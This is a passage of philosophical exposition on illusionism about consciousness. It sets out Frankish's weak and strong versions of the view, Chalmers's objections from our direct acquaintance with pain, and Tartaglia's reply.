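The same argument can apply to experience. If brain processes fully explain why we believe we have experiences, perhaps we should stop trusting that belief too. Frankish defends this view, *illusionism*, with the example of a man who seems to bend spoons with his mind. We could revise physics to allow for psychic powers, explain his powers by known forces, or look for the trick. Dualists take the first approach to experience, most physicalists take the second, and illusionists take the third by trying to explain why we seem to have experiences that feel like something.

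*Weak* illusionists think that experience is real but misleads us about its nature, for example by seeming non-physical. Smart could have accepted this view. *Strong* illusionists, such as Frankish, think that nothing has the felt quality that pain seems to have. Chalmers argues that only the strong version would remove the hard problem, because if pain really feels like something, we still have to explain why, even if pain is physical.

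Chalmers rejects the strong version of illusionism because people obviously feel pain, and on that view nobody does. Frankish argues in *Not Disillusioned* (2016) that this assumes the point in dispute. Illusionists agree that the intuition is powerful, but think it wiser not to trust it for now. Chalmers answers that his evidence is the pain, not his belief that he is in pain. He thinks that we are directly acquainted with our experiences, so a belief about pain can be justified even if something other than the pain caused it. Tartaglia adds in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?* that debunking experience threatens physics too, because we relied on experience to form our picture of the physical world.

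Chalmers seems right that pain is better evidence than any premise in the argument against it. But he admits that if brain processes would make us say we were conscious whether or not we were, it seems a lucky coincidence that we are right. He thinks the best way to avoid this coincidence would be to show that consciousness itself plays a causal role in those processes, but nobody has shown how. Identity theorists also avoid it, because they think pain is one of those processes.

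A believer in souls can't use this defence of pain to defend the soul. A toothache may be enough to make me certain that something hurts, but I can't tell from it whether an animal, a brain or a soul is feeling the pain.
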